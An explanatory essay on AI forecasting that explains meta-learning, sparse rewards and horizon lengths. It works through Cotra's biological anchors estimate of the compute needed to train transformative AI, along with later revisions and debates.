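# Does transformative AI need to learn how to learn, and do long tasks with sparse feedback slow its training?

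## What do learning to learn, task horizon and sparse feedback mean?

Transformative AI is forecasters' term for artificial intelligence that would affect the economy or science about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when it might arrive, partly because they disagree about what it would need to learn. Today's systems gain most of their skills in a training phase that uses far more examples than any person sees, whereas a new employee can learn an unfamiliar job in a few months. Some forecasters think a transformative system would need something like the employee's ability, and that training this ability would take an enormous amount of computation because each trial run takes so long to judge. Cotra (2020) quantified this argument in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The argument draws on a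 few ideas from machine learning that are each simple but easy to confuse with one another.

### How feedback changes a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that start out random. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarizes Cotra's report for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. Developers feed the network a photograph, compare its output ("dog" or "cat") with the correct label, and adjust the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. They repeat this with a million other pictures.

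The usual method for shifting the weights is gradient descent. A formula called the loss turns each output into a single number, which is high when the output is bad. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: which way the loss would move, and how steeply, if that weight alone changed a little. Each weight takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

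The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. In practice, developers estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at a time, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because these estimates are noisy, training takes many steps. Each step requires a loss, which depends on feedback on the output, so developers can't compute the slope until that feedback arrives.

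Language models get this feedback with almost no extra work. In next-token prediction, the first stage of their training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text itself supplies the answer, so a page of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts into roughly 3,000 years of human reading. This kind of feedback is called dense because there is a learning signal at nearly every step.

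Reinforcement learning has no answer key. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard set-up. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One complete attempt at the task is an episode. Training aims to maximise the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

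total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes those that went with a high total more likely. No one shows the agent the action it should have taken.

Feedback is sparse when the reward comes only once or not at all, as it does in many tasks. MiniGrid, for example, is a collection of small grid puzzles. In one of them, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, choosing among seven actions at each step. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses several of these puzzles and gives a reward only at the end of a successful episode. The agent may take a hundred steps and receive a single reward, with no information about which steps earned it. Researchers call working this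 out credit assignment.

### Delay and rarity

The task horizon is the time from an action to the feedback needed to judge it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay by a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compares balancing a pole on one hand with running a company. Someone balancing a pole finds out in less than a second whether the last movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good. According to the essay, the second horizon can be up to 100 million times longer than the first.

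A long horizon and sparse feedback both make learning hard, but they are different properties. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the literature for often treating them as one. It defines delay by how long an action takes to have its effect, and sparsity by how seldom actions make any difference to the outcome.

Long horizons and sparse feedback can occur separately. A shopkeeper who orders stock every day from a supplier four weeks away faces a long horizon but gets dense feedback, because after the first month she learns every day how an order placed four weeks earlier turned out. When someone guesses the code of a four-digit lock, the horizon is short because they see the result of each guess at once. But the feedback is very sparse, since 9,999 of the 10,000 possible guesses produce the same failure.

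A long task also doesn't always have a long delay. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures delay by the credit assignment length, which is the number of steps before the best action has earned strictly more reward than any worse one. In its passive mazes, the agent must remember an observation from the start of an episode that can last up to 1,500 steps, but the credit assignment length is only one step. Its active mazes have episodes of up to 500 steps, and the credit assignment length is the entire episode.

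Still, the two properties often occur together. If the only reward arrives at the last step, feedback is rare, and Ni and colleagues show from their definition that the delay for the first action is the full length of the episode. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such problems episodic and compares many real-world problems to Go, where the result comes only when the game is over. A research project that gets a single verdict after two years is the same kind of problem.

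### Learning to learn

Ordinary training produces a model for a particular task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. Its test results don't show whether it could tell cats from horses, and ten pictures of each animal would be too few for a standard learner to train properly on the new task. Meta-learning instead trains a system on a family of related tasks so that it can learn a new task from that family quickly. The aim is sample efficiency, which means needing little data or experience to reach a given level of skill.

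Learning to learn involves two loops. The inner loop is the learning that the trained system does on one new task. The outer loop is the training that runs the inner loop on many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the weights so that the inner loop works better next time. The outer loop can be as slow and inefficient as ordinary SGD and still produce an inner loop that learns quickly and efficiently.

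A maze experiment shows both at work. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, drawing at random from 1,000 combinations of layout and target position. The agent had two attempts at each maze, of at most 250 steps apiece. Its network was recurrent, which means that it carried along a set of internal numbers, updated at every step, that could serve as a memory. The researchers kept these numbers from the first attempt to the second and wiped them before the next maze. Reaching the target earned a reward of 1, while hitting a wall cost 0.001 and every step cost 0.04. (The charge for each step is the same in whatever direction the agent goes, so it does little to point the way. Duan and colleagues describe the rewards as very sparse even though a number arrives at every step.)

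The outer loop maximised the total reward over both attempts, so exploring on the first attempt could be worthwhile if it led to a higher reward on the second. The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 mazes generated separately from the training set. Its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The slow training was over and the weights no longer changed, so the improvement within a maze came from the internal numbers, in which the agent had stored something about where it had been.

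The agent occasionally lost track of the target and explored again on the second attempt. It had trained with only two attempts per maze. When the researchers allowed five, its paths on the last three averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, slightly longer than on the second, so it roughly maintained its performance but didn't improve. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes the same basic pattern in larger random mazes, with roundabout routes at first and near-optimal ones later in the same maze.

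Researchers can get a useful data point on whether the outer loop's change to the weights has made the agent better at *running* a maze from one attempt. To judge whether the change has made it better at *learning* a maze, they need both attempts, which together can take up to 500 steps. Beck and colleagues explain formally that if meta-learning is treated as a single reinforcement learning problem, one episode is an entire trial, made up of many ordinary episodes.

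Meta-learning may have a long horizon because a learner needs time to learn before anyone can tell how well it learns. Two attempts at a toy maze take little time, but people need hours to learn to play an unfamiliar video game well, so Cotra assumes that one data point for "learns new games as fast as a person" would take an hour of play. One data point for learning a trade might take years. Signs of progress along the way might make it possible to judge the learner sooner, and much of the later dispute is about how much sooner.

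According to Beck and colleagues, meta-learning also takes significantly more data than standard training, and the resulting learner may do worse on tasks unlike those it trained on. They expect it to be worthwhile despite these drawbacks when a system has to adapt often, as with a kitchen robot that faces a different layout in every house.

### What changes when a system learns something new

The maze agent's improvement between attempts is a small example of in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from what is in its input, without any change to its weights. Language models do this too. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game and a few sample hands, the model may play better for the rest of the conversation.

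GPT-3 could already pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, without its developers having to build an explicit outer loop of card games. However, Cotra judged in 2020 that a person would finish most of the tasks in question in under a minute and would know how to do them from the description alone. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly reproduce behaviour that researchers once engineered through special training schemes, and that it is still hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning.

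In ordinary retraining, by contrast, developers collect new data, run gradient descent again and release a model with new weights. The new version can know much more than the last, but each copy in use learns nothing lasting from its own work.

Continual learning means that a deployed system keeps what it learns over weeks or months and builds on it, as a good employee does. The term doesn't specify the mechanism, so the system might update its weights as it works or keep some other lasting memory. The maze agent couldn't learn continually because the researchers wiped its memory before every new maze. An excellent in-context learner could fail to learn continually for the same reason.

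### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" causes a good deal of trouble in this literature. So far it has meant the delay before feedback on an action. (Papers on reinforcement learning also use it for the maximum length of an episode, which sets an upper limit on that delay.)

Cotra's effective horizon length, by contrast, is a multiplier in a formula for the compute needed for training. It is the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human experience, which for a language model means processing about three or four words, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. If the task is to say whether a sentence is true or false, the effective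 horizon length might be the length of the sentence. Delayed feedback, sparse rewards, chance in the outcomes, and rare but important situations all lengthen it. The combination lock has a feedback delay of one second but a long effective horizon, since it may take thousands of guesses to find out whether a change to the guesser helped.

The third meaning comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces discussion of AI horizons back to Cotra's report, but notes that her definition differs from the later one. METR's figure measures what a finished model can do, and does not directly show how long anyone waited for feedback while training it.

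One task can have three different horizons. A programming task that takes a skilled person eight hours is an eight-hour task on METR's scale. An AI agent might write the program in twenty minutes and run the tests immediately, so it would get feedback on its first action after about twenty minutes. The effective horizon length might be longer than twenty minutes if the tests are unreliable, or far shorter if the agent learned most of the relevant skill through next-token prediction. A forecaster who mistakes one horizon for another can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

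The argument about transformative AI depends on whether such a system needs to learn new things about as efficiently as a person does and, if so, how much it would cost to train that ability when a single test of the learner might last an hour, a month or several years. High forecasts of training cost are justified only if the system needs this ability and the ability is expensive to train. If useful systems can do without it, the cost of training it matters much less.

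## Why might a transformative AI have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person?

Cotra's argument that a transformative AI might have to learn efficiently takes up only a few pages in the third part of her July 2020 report, and she presents much of it as a best guess. The numbered steps below set out the argument.

1. A single model that transforms the economy on its own would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.
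2. Learning algorithms that people write by hand, such as gradient descent, are far less efficient than human learning and don't seem on track to catch up soon.
3. Developers would therefore probably have to obtain the efficient learner through meta-learning.
4. Evolution selected animals for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

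If all of this is right, the effective horizon length is months or years of subjective time, and training takes a very large amount of computation. But Cotra calls generation times a "naive" default, names the effective horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She also takes only the length of a single test from evolution here. The claim that training would take as much computation as natural selection did is a separate hypothesis in her report, to which she gives much less weight.

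### What "on its own" requires

A transformative model, in Cotra's sense, must make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Cotra sees two ways for one model to do this. It could take over such a wide range of jobs that large parts of the economy speed up almost immediately to the pace at which AI workers think. Or it could make research and development much more than ten times faster, so that some new technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, raises growth a couple of years later.

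A model that replaces any given worker has to pick up new skills on the job, because workers do. A model that runs research has to navigate a complex field with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with the model. Either way, much of what the model needs to know wouldn't be in its training data.

The conclusion depends heavily on one model doing all this alone. Cotra's definition of transformative AI, as she gave it on the podcast AXRP in 2021, covers "a software program or set of software programs". A set of specialised programs would meet this definition even if none of them could learn a new trade. She also thought it likely that models trained on short tasks, with methods close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples include customer service, scheduling, routine coding and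 fiddly factory work such as tying knots. This work comes in short, fairly repetitive chunks, and developers can collect examples of it or build an environment for models to practise in.

Whether a collection of such models could transform the economy with human help depends largely on how much work they leave for people. If specialised models do 90% of the work on a research project instantly, and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the project takes a tenth of the time, and speeding up the models further can't shorten it. Cotra's research route needs a speed-up of much more than tenfold, so people could keep only a few per cent of the work, unless they can divide it among many more people. The remaining tasks would also probably be the unfamiliar ones, since narrow models can't do those. The objection therefore weakens her claim but doesn't refute it.

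Retraining could also make up for slow learning. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains that tuning a system to learn quickly makes sense only when the data for each new task is limited, as it is for people, whose lives are short. Software faces that limit less often. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn an insurer's claims rules, a thousand copies at work could gather it in the time one person would take, and developers could retrain the model on the pooled record. But this works only where the experience exists. If a laboratory has run twenty experiments on a new material, having more copies of a model read the results doesn't provide more data.

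### How far gradient descent lags behind people

Cotra's evidence for the gap includes the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on, which she says would take a person 3,000 years to read. At the implied speed of about three tokens a second, roughly a hundred people would have to read day and night from birth to age 30 to get through it. She writes that GPT-3 had seen many times more than a person about almost any topic but was still much less useful in virtually every job that depends on language.

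Her explanation is that people can work out what a new piece of information should change. For example, someone who hears that a colleague has moved to Lisbon stops saving her a seat at lunch and sends her post to a new address. Gradient descent instead applies the same formula to every training example. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more sample-efficient, so Cotra thought they were fairly unlikely to hand-design an algorithm that came close to human learning.

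One objection to the comparison is that people learn from much more than words. Readers debated this in the comments on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). One estimated a person's sensory input at about 10¹⁵ bits, based on a million bits a second for a billion seconds (some thirty years). GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 6 × 10¹² bits at 20 bits per token, so by this measure the person has had more than a hundred times as much data. That reader still thought people learned abstract subjects more efficiently, partly because much visual input is redundant. The case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, suggests that visual experience can explain only part of the difference.

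*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues against another possibility, that evolution has already trained the brain before birth. The genome is far too small to hold anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution more probably found good settings and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. The essay also compares an educated person with a model that has finished its general training. The model still needs a great deal of data for each additional skill, whereas the person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This comparison is more relevant to Cotra's argument, since a new employee also arrives with an education.

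Cotra disagreed with people who, by 2022, were citing EfficientZero, a game-playing system, as proof that gradient descent had reached human efficiency. EfficientZero took a couple of hours per game to learn how the game worked (for example, that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal) and then chose its moves by searching ahead. She estimated that a person would grasp those facts in 15 to 60 seconds, though the person has seen many things move before. She would have been more persuaded by a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

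Even a wide gap doesn't prove that the better learner must come from meta-learning. Researchers might still write a much better algorithm, and Cotra allowed for this in 2022. The line between the two is also less sharp than it sounds. One popular method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is its slope and α is the learning rate. The outer brackets contain the result of one ordinary gradient step. The method adjusts the starting weights so that a single such step achieves as much as possible on a new task. The hand-written algorithm still does the learning on each task, but from a better starting point. In this simplest version, a trial of the learner lasts only one step.

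### Whether evolution's generations are a good guide

Meta-learning is naturally compared to evolution, with evolution as the outer loop and an animal's lifetime as the inner loop. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) cites a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan in which evolution selected for faster learning. Cotra observes that bees, mice and crows can learn skills their ancestors never needed, and that dogs learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She infers that over hundreds of millions of generations, selection shaped the brain's architecture, motivation and attention, the course of childhood, and the rules by which connections between neurons change.

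Finding out which of two animals learns better may not take a whole generation. Natural selection depends on how many offspring survive, which is also affected by disease, predators and luck. Animals have to grow up before they can breed, so generations would be long even if differences in learning were obvious within an afternoon. A developer who wants a good learner can test how well it learns and score the results directly.

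A generation may be too short in another respect, because one lifetime is very weak evidence about which of two similar genomes is better. Suppose that animals leave two surviving offspring on average, with a variance of two, and that one genome raises the average by 1%. It would take about 40,000 lifetimes with each genome for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. All of that experience counts towards the effective horizon length, so evolution's horizon for small improvements could be thousands of generations. Generation time therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for a training run's horizon.

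Simulated evolution can work with much shorter lives. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), networks evolved over 1,000 generations to learn simple tasks, such as judging whether two stimuli were equal. Each lifetime lasted about 400 one-second trials, or less than seven minutes of simulated time. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), each agent's lifetime was eight attempts at a maze, with at most 1,600 steps in total. The agents tended to try new directions after a poor attempt and to reuse the shortcuts they found.

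These lifetimes were long enough for the skills tested, which were very simple. The experiments suggest that the length of the test depends on the skill, but they don't show that seven-minute tests could select a system able to learn a profession. Cotra expressed a similar view in 2022, when she expected that, without clever tricks, the horizon would be roughly the time a person needs to learn an average skill in the training set. Her median estimate had been several subjective hours, far below the months or years that generation times suggest.

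A developer might also stop a test early if the better learner is already ahead. But early scores can be misleading. A programming student who spends her first month on theory may write worse code in week four than a classmate who copies examples, and better code in month six. The maze agents of Duan and colleagues also had a reason to explore first. If early progress predicts later progress well, the effective horizon could be a small fraction of the time it takes to master the skill. Cotra listed several ways to shorten the horizon, such as having people reward behaviour that usually leads to better results later.

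### Kokotajlo and Shah on data efficiency

Soon after Cotra's report appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rohin Shah, who had summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, discussed whether transformative AI has to be data-efficient at all. Kokotajlo had just criticised the common argument that AI must be far away because the brain has some remarkable property that nobody knows how to reproduce. He compared this with doubts about flight. Even if people didn't know how birds stay up for so long without flapping, a forecaster could have done well by comparing the power-to-weight ratios of engines and birds. Shah replied that anyone making this kind of argument must also explain why the property is necessary and why it won't follow quickly once everything else is in place.

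Kokotajlo guessed that Shah would call data efficiency both necessary and hard to achieve. Shah did expect neural network training to stay less data-efficient than people, because evolution can build in prior knowledge that engineers will find hard to supply, and networks need extra data to compensate. But he approached the question through computing power. He used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how much data a brain-sized network would need. On this approach, a less data-efficient network needs more computing power to train. Kokotajlo saw that this supported later dates for transformative AI, which might not have to be data-efficient in general but would have to be if it were to arrive soon.

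His best argument for the other side was that GPT-3 had learned a surprising amount from text alone, with a very short horizon and a small network compared with the brain. A system that improved on it in all these respects might therefore manage some transformative tasks with a horizon that was still short. Developers could also combine a lot of next-word prediction with a few tasks lasting days, and the average horizon would still be short.

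Shah agreed about the combination and had suggested something similar to Cotra. His strongest objection was that a horizon is a property of a task, not of a model or its training algorithm. He argued that the scaling laws come from easy tasks, so anyone who redefines the horizon needs another way to account for the difficulty of a transformative task. He also doubted that the issue mattered as much as Kokotajlo thought. When Shah put all his weight on short horizons, his median date was 2041, about ten years earlier than before. Kokotajlo got 2031 by doing the same, though both had also changed other assumptions.

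Shah treats inefficiency as a cost, which seems right for any skill with plenty of examples to buy or generate. This works less well for the laboratory with twenty results, where spending more on computing doesn't produce more data unless someone can build a good simulation. Efficient learning is therefore most clearly necessary in work that is new or changes quickly. The question for forecasters is whether AI could transform the economy by starting with other kinds of work.

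### Why Cotra changed her mind in 2022

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra wrote that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn new things very efficiently. Two years earlier, she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research in particular. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering. If that automation made AI progress ten times faster, an AI scientist that would otherwise take ten years to build would take about one.

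Programming is a good subject for an inefficient learner because there is so much material to learn from. AI developers can train models on public code, companies' private code and perhaps recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out some of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Cotra therefore expected coding models trained on short tasks to speed up AI research enormously while staying close to what they had seen in training. She expected systems that learn entirely new skills efficiently to come later.

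She gave up the claim that the first transformative systems needed to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. But she had seen little evidence in those two years that meta-learning for long, difficult skills would take less training than she had thought, or that machine learning could match human efficiency without meta-learning. She still didn't count language models' in-context learning as evidence, since a bilingual person would also pick up a translation task from two examples almost at once.

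Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. She later rounded that median to 2050 and moved it to about 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. The lower bar and the reduced need for meta-learning came first in her rough ranking of reasons. But she also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, and cited faster progress than forecasters had predicted on some benchmarks, so her change of view about learning accounts for only part of the ten-year shift. By the time of a discussion in 2023, her median had moved again, to 2036, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*.

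Some readers of the update doubted the new route. One argued that computing power limits AI research as well as human labour, so automated researchers would still have to wait for the computing power to run large experiments. Another accepted that programs could search through small changes to architectures and training methods, but didn't see why this would lead to automated science. This reader suggested that inventing a learning algorithm much more efficient than gradient descent might do so, but that the search for one is far less clearly defined. If so, automated AI researchers could face the difficulty Cotra described in 2020, since they would have to make progress on an unfamiliar problem with few examples to learn from.

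## How much would long horizons add to the cost of training?

If a learner has to work for a long time before anyone can judge it, its developers must pay to run it through each trial, and through enough trials to train it. Cotra expressed this as a formula:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

The result is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so one useful data point takes F × H FLOP. The last factor, K·P^α, is the number of data points required for training. P is the number of parameters in the model, and the constants K and α describe how the amount of data required grows with P.

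### What the factors stand for

Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She sets F ten times higher, at about 10¹⁶, to allow roughly for how 2020 architectures compare with the brain.

Cotra gets from F to P by estimating how many FLOP per second a model performs for each parameter. In common types of network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per output. A model working at human speed might need to produce 0.1 to 10 outputs per second, since people read about four words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

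The exponent α has a central value of 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. It also needs about ten times as much compute to run for each subjective second, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute. Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies training compute by only ten, because H appears in the formula once and without an exponent. This linear-in-horizon heuristic assumes that training needs the same number of data points however long the horizon is, so if each one takes twice as long to produce, the model has to run for twice as long. Theory and experiments can test that assumption.

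H measures how much the model has to run, which can be less than the delay before feedback. Suppose a model spends an hour deciding whether to invest in a company, and the result becomes clear five years later. If developers can simulate those five years cheaply, they pay for only about an hour of the model's time per decision. Cotra expects that running an environment will usually cost much less than running the agent in it, and lists this as one reason effective horizons might be shorter than they look.

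The formula also leaves out calendar time. For horizons of subjective years, Cotra expects developers to run the model thousands of times faster than a person thinks, so a few subjective years might pass in a few hours. At that speed, 10,000 successive updates to the weights, each waiting three hours for its results, would still take almost three and a half years. Buying more chips would shorten this only to the extent that developers can run trials side by side. Human feedback could make up only a tiny part of such training, and running the model faster would not shorten a month-long laboratory experiment.

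### A thousandfold between classes

Cotra considered horizons from one to one billion subjective seconds (about 32 years) and divided them into three classes. Within each class, she treated every tenfold range as equally likely.

| Class | Range of H | Middle value | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
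| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The lower end is close to the shortest horizons on which developers were training models in 2020. The upper end is longer than a human generation took in the conditions in which people evolved. (Cotra's text starts the long class at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip, because she also says that each of the three classes spans a factor of a thousand, and a median of one year fits only if the class starts at 1.7 weeks.) Epoch AI's summary swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short class and 20% to the long one. Cotra's explanation supports the table's figures. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training, and she thought that the reasons for expecting a long horizon might weaken by two or three orders of magnitude once developers found ways round them.

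A single case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Cotra uses K = 1,700 in an estimate for a model that learns video games. With P = 3 × 10¹⁴ and α = 0.8, P^α is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by F = 10¹⁶ gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon. The middle horizons of the three classes then give:

- short: 6.5 × 10³⁰ × 32 ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP
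- medium: 6.5 × 10³⁰ × 32,000 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP
- long: 6.5 × 10³⁰ × 32 million ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

These results are about twenty, seven and two times Cotra's medians. She derived her medians from probability distributions for all the factors, and the median of a product can differ from the product of typical values, especially when some distributions are lopsided. But the classes differ only in H, and each range of H is a thousand times the previous one, so the medians should also be a thousand times apart. Cotra's rounded figures are about 3,000 times apart, while Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² for the short class and 10³⁷ for the long one, an average factor of about 300 between successive classes. None of these figures is precise enough for a factor of three to matter.

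No one could have afforded to train any of these models in 2020. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for that year, the short-horizon median would have cost $100 trillion, or about a year of world economic output. The medium-horizon median would have cost about 3,000 years of output, and the long-horizon median about ten million years. Training any of them would require better algorithms and much cheaper computing, so the forecast was about how quickly those would arrive.

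The three classes get 65% of the weight. Another 25% goes to three hypotheses that aren't divided by horizon length, and the last 10% to the possibility that training needs more compute than any of the hypotheses predict. One of those three, the genome hypothesis, uses the same formula as the classes. It keeps F at 10¹⁶ and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but takes the number of parameters from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Training so few parameters takes far fewer data points, and the median falls to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, less than for the medium class. A long horizon therefore adds a great deal of compute only if the model also needs a great many long trials.

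### When a model learns from both long and short tasks

A general-purpose model has to learn grammar, facts, short calculations and long projects, each with its own horizon, so no one would train it only on tasks that last a year. The H in the formula is therefore the average horizon across all the data points.

Cotra illustrates this with an imaginary agent that has to control a complicated body. Learning to move at all is very hard, but the agent finds out at once whether a movement worked. It also has to learn that only walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. That lesson has a very long horizon but is simple, so it might take few examples. If N data points go towards learning to move and M towards learning the direction, the average horizon is

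(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If one data point in 10,000 has the long horizon, the average horizon is about two steps, so the long-horizon data only doubles the cost of training. If one in ten has it, the average is about 1,000 steps. Cotra doubts that anyone can divide a real network's learning this neatly, but she finds the picture plausible.

By the same calculation, if a share p of the data has horizon H, the average horizon is at least p × H, however short the rest is. If 1% of the data points last a subjective year, the average is at least 3.65 days, well inside the medium class. For the average to fall to 32 seconds, the short class's middle value, only about one data point in a million could last a year. Anyone who expects a short effective horizon therefore has to believe either that the year-long skills aren't needed, or that the model can learn them from a tiny share of its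 training data.

One guess at this share comes from the genome hypothesis. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network with a million times fewer parameters than usual for its amount of computation. She gives more weight to the idea that an ordinary network might need only as many long data points as the genome's size suggests. With α = 0.8, training 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters takes about 1/30,000 as many data points as training 3 × 10¹⁴. If each long data point takes five years, together they add about an hour and a half to the average horizon.

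Cotra also describes a model in which the number of data points falls steadily as the horizon gets longer. It has ten levels, at 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to a billion. A share q of all the data goes to the first level, the same share of what remains goes to the second, and so on. To reproduce her results, the last level has to take everything left over. The average horizon is then

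q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

For q = 0.2, the first nine levels add up to about 3.8 million seconds and the last adds about 134 million, for a total of 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. For q = 0.8, the first nine levels add up to about 409 seconds and the last adds 512, for a total of 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. These match Cotra's figures. The table includes two other values of q.

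| q | Share of data at the longest level | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

The results differ so much because each level has horizons ten times as long as the one before but only (1 − q) times as much data. If q is below 0.9, the longer level contributes more to the average, and this advantage compounds over nine steps. Even at q = 0.8, the data with the longest horizon, about one data point in two million, supplies more than half of the average. Going from q = 0.2 to q = 0.8 cuts the cost of training by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody had measured q or knew whether real training would follow this pattern.

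Cotra began her investigation thinking that long tasks would make up most of the training. By the end she was very uncertain whether they would, whether next-word prediction would, or whether training would be closer to the decaying mixture. She also found that people's intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive.

### Later versions of the estimate

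In 2022, DeepMind found in its Chinchilla experiments that developers with more computing power should increase a language model's size and its training data in equal proportion. This changed researchers' view of how much data large models need, and it raises α in the formula from 0.8 to about 1. The constant K also changes. The usual rule of thumb from these experiments is about 20 tokens per parameter. If one token counts as one data point, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many as in the case above.

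This raises the estimate for all three horizon classes equally, so the gaps between them stay the same. The Chinchilla result itself showed that developers could train better models without spending more on compute. They had been training models that were too large on too little text, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than a model four times its size that had used about as much compute. Cotra's formula takes the size of the model from the brain, so it counts the extra data but not the reduction in model size.

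*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) handles poor feedback in a different way. It starts from a scaling law for language models and works out how much data a developer should use with a model of N parameters to get the best result from a given amount of compute:

data points = (D_c / r) × (N / N_c)^r

The exponent r, which corresponds to α, lies between 0.5 and 1. D_c and N_c are constants that depend on the task. D_c is low for tasks with rich, frequent feedback and high for very long reinforcement learning tasks and meta-learning. A tenfold rise in D_c means the same model needs ten times as much data, so a long horizon raises the number of data points needed rather than the cost of each. The effect on the total cost can be the same, but the essay doesn't tie D_c to the length of the task. It uses a wide range of values for D_c, which is partly why its estimate of the data needed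 to match the brain ranges from 10¹² to 10²⁶ points.

The essay also estimates that the largest projects could afford between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP over the following 20 to 50 years, assuming budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and no improvement in algorithms. Cotra's short-horizon median falls within this range, her medium-horizon median is just above it, and her long-horizon median is 10,000 times its upper end. By these estimates, cheaper hardware and a national effort might be enough for a short horizon, but a long one would also require much better algorithms.

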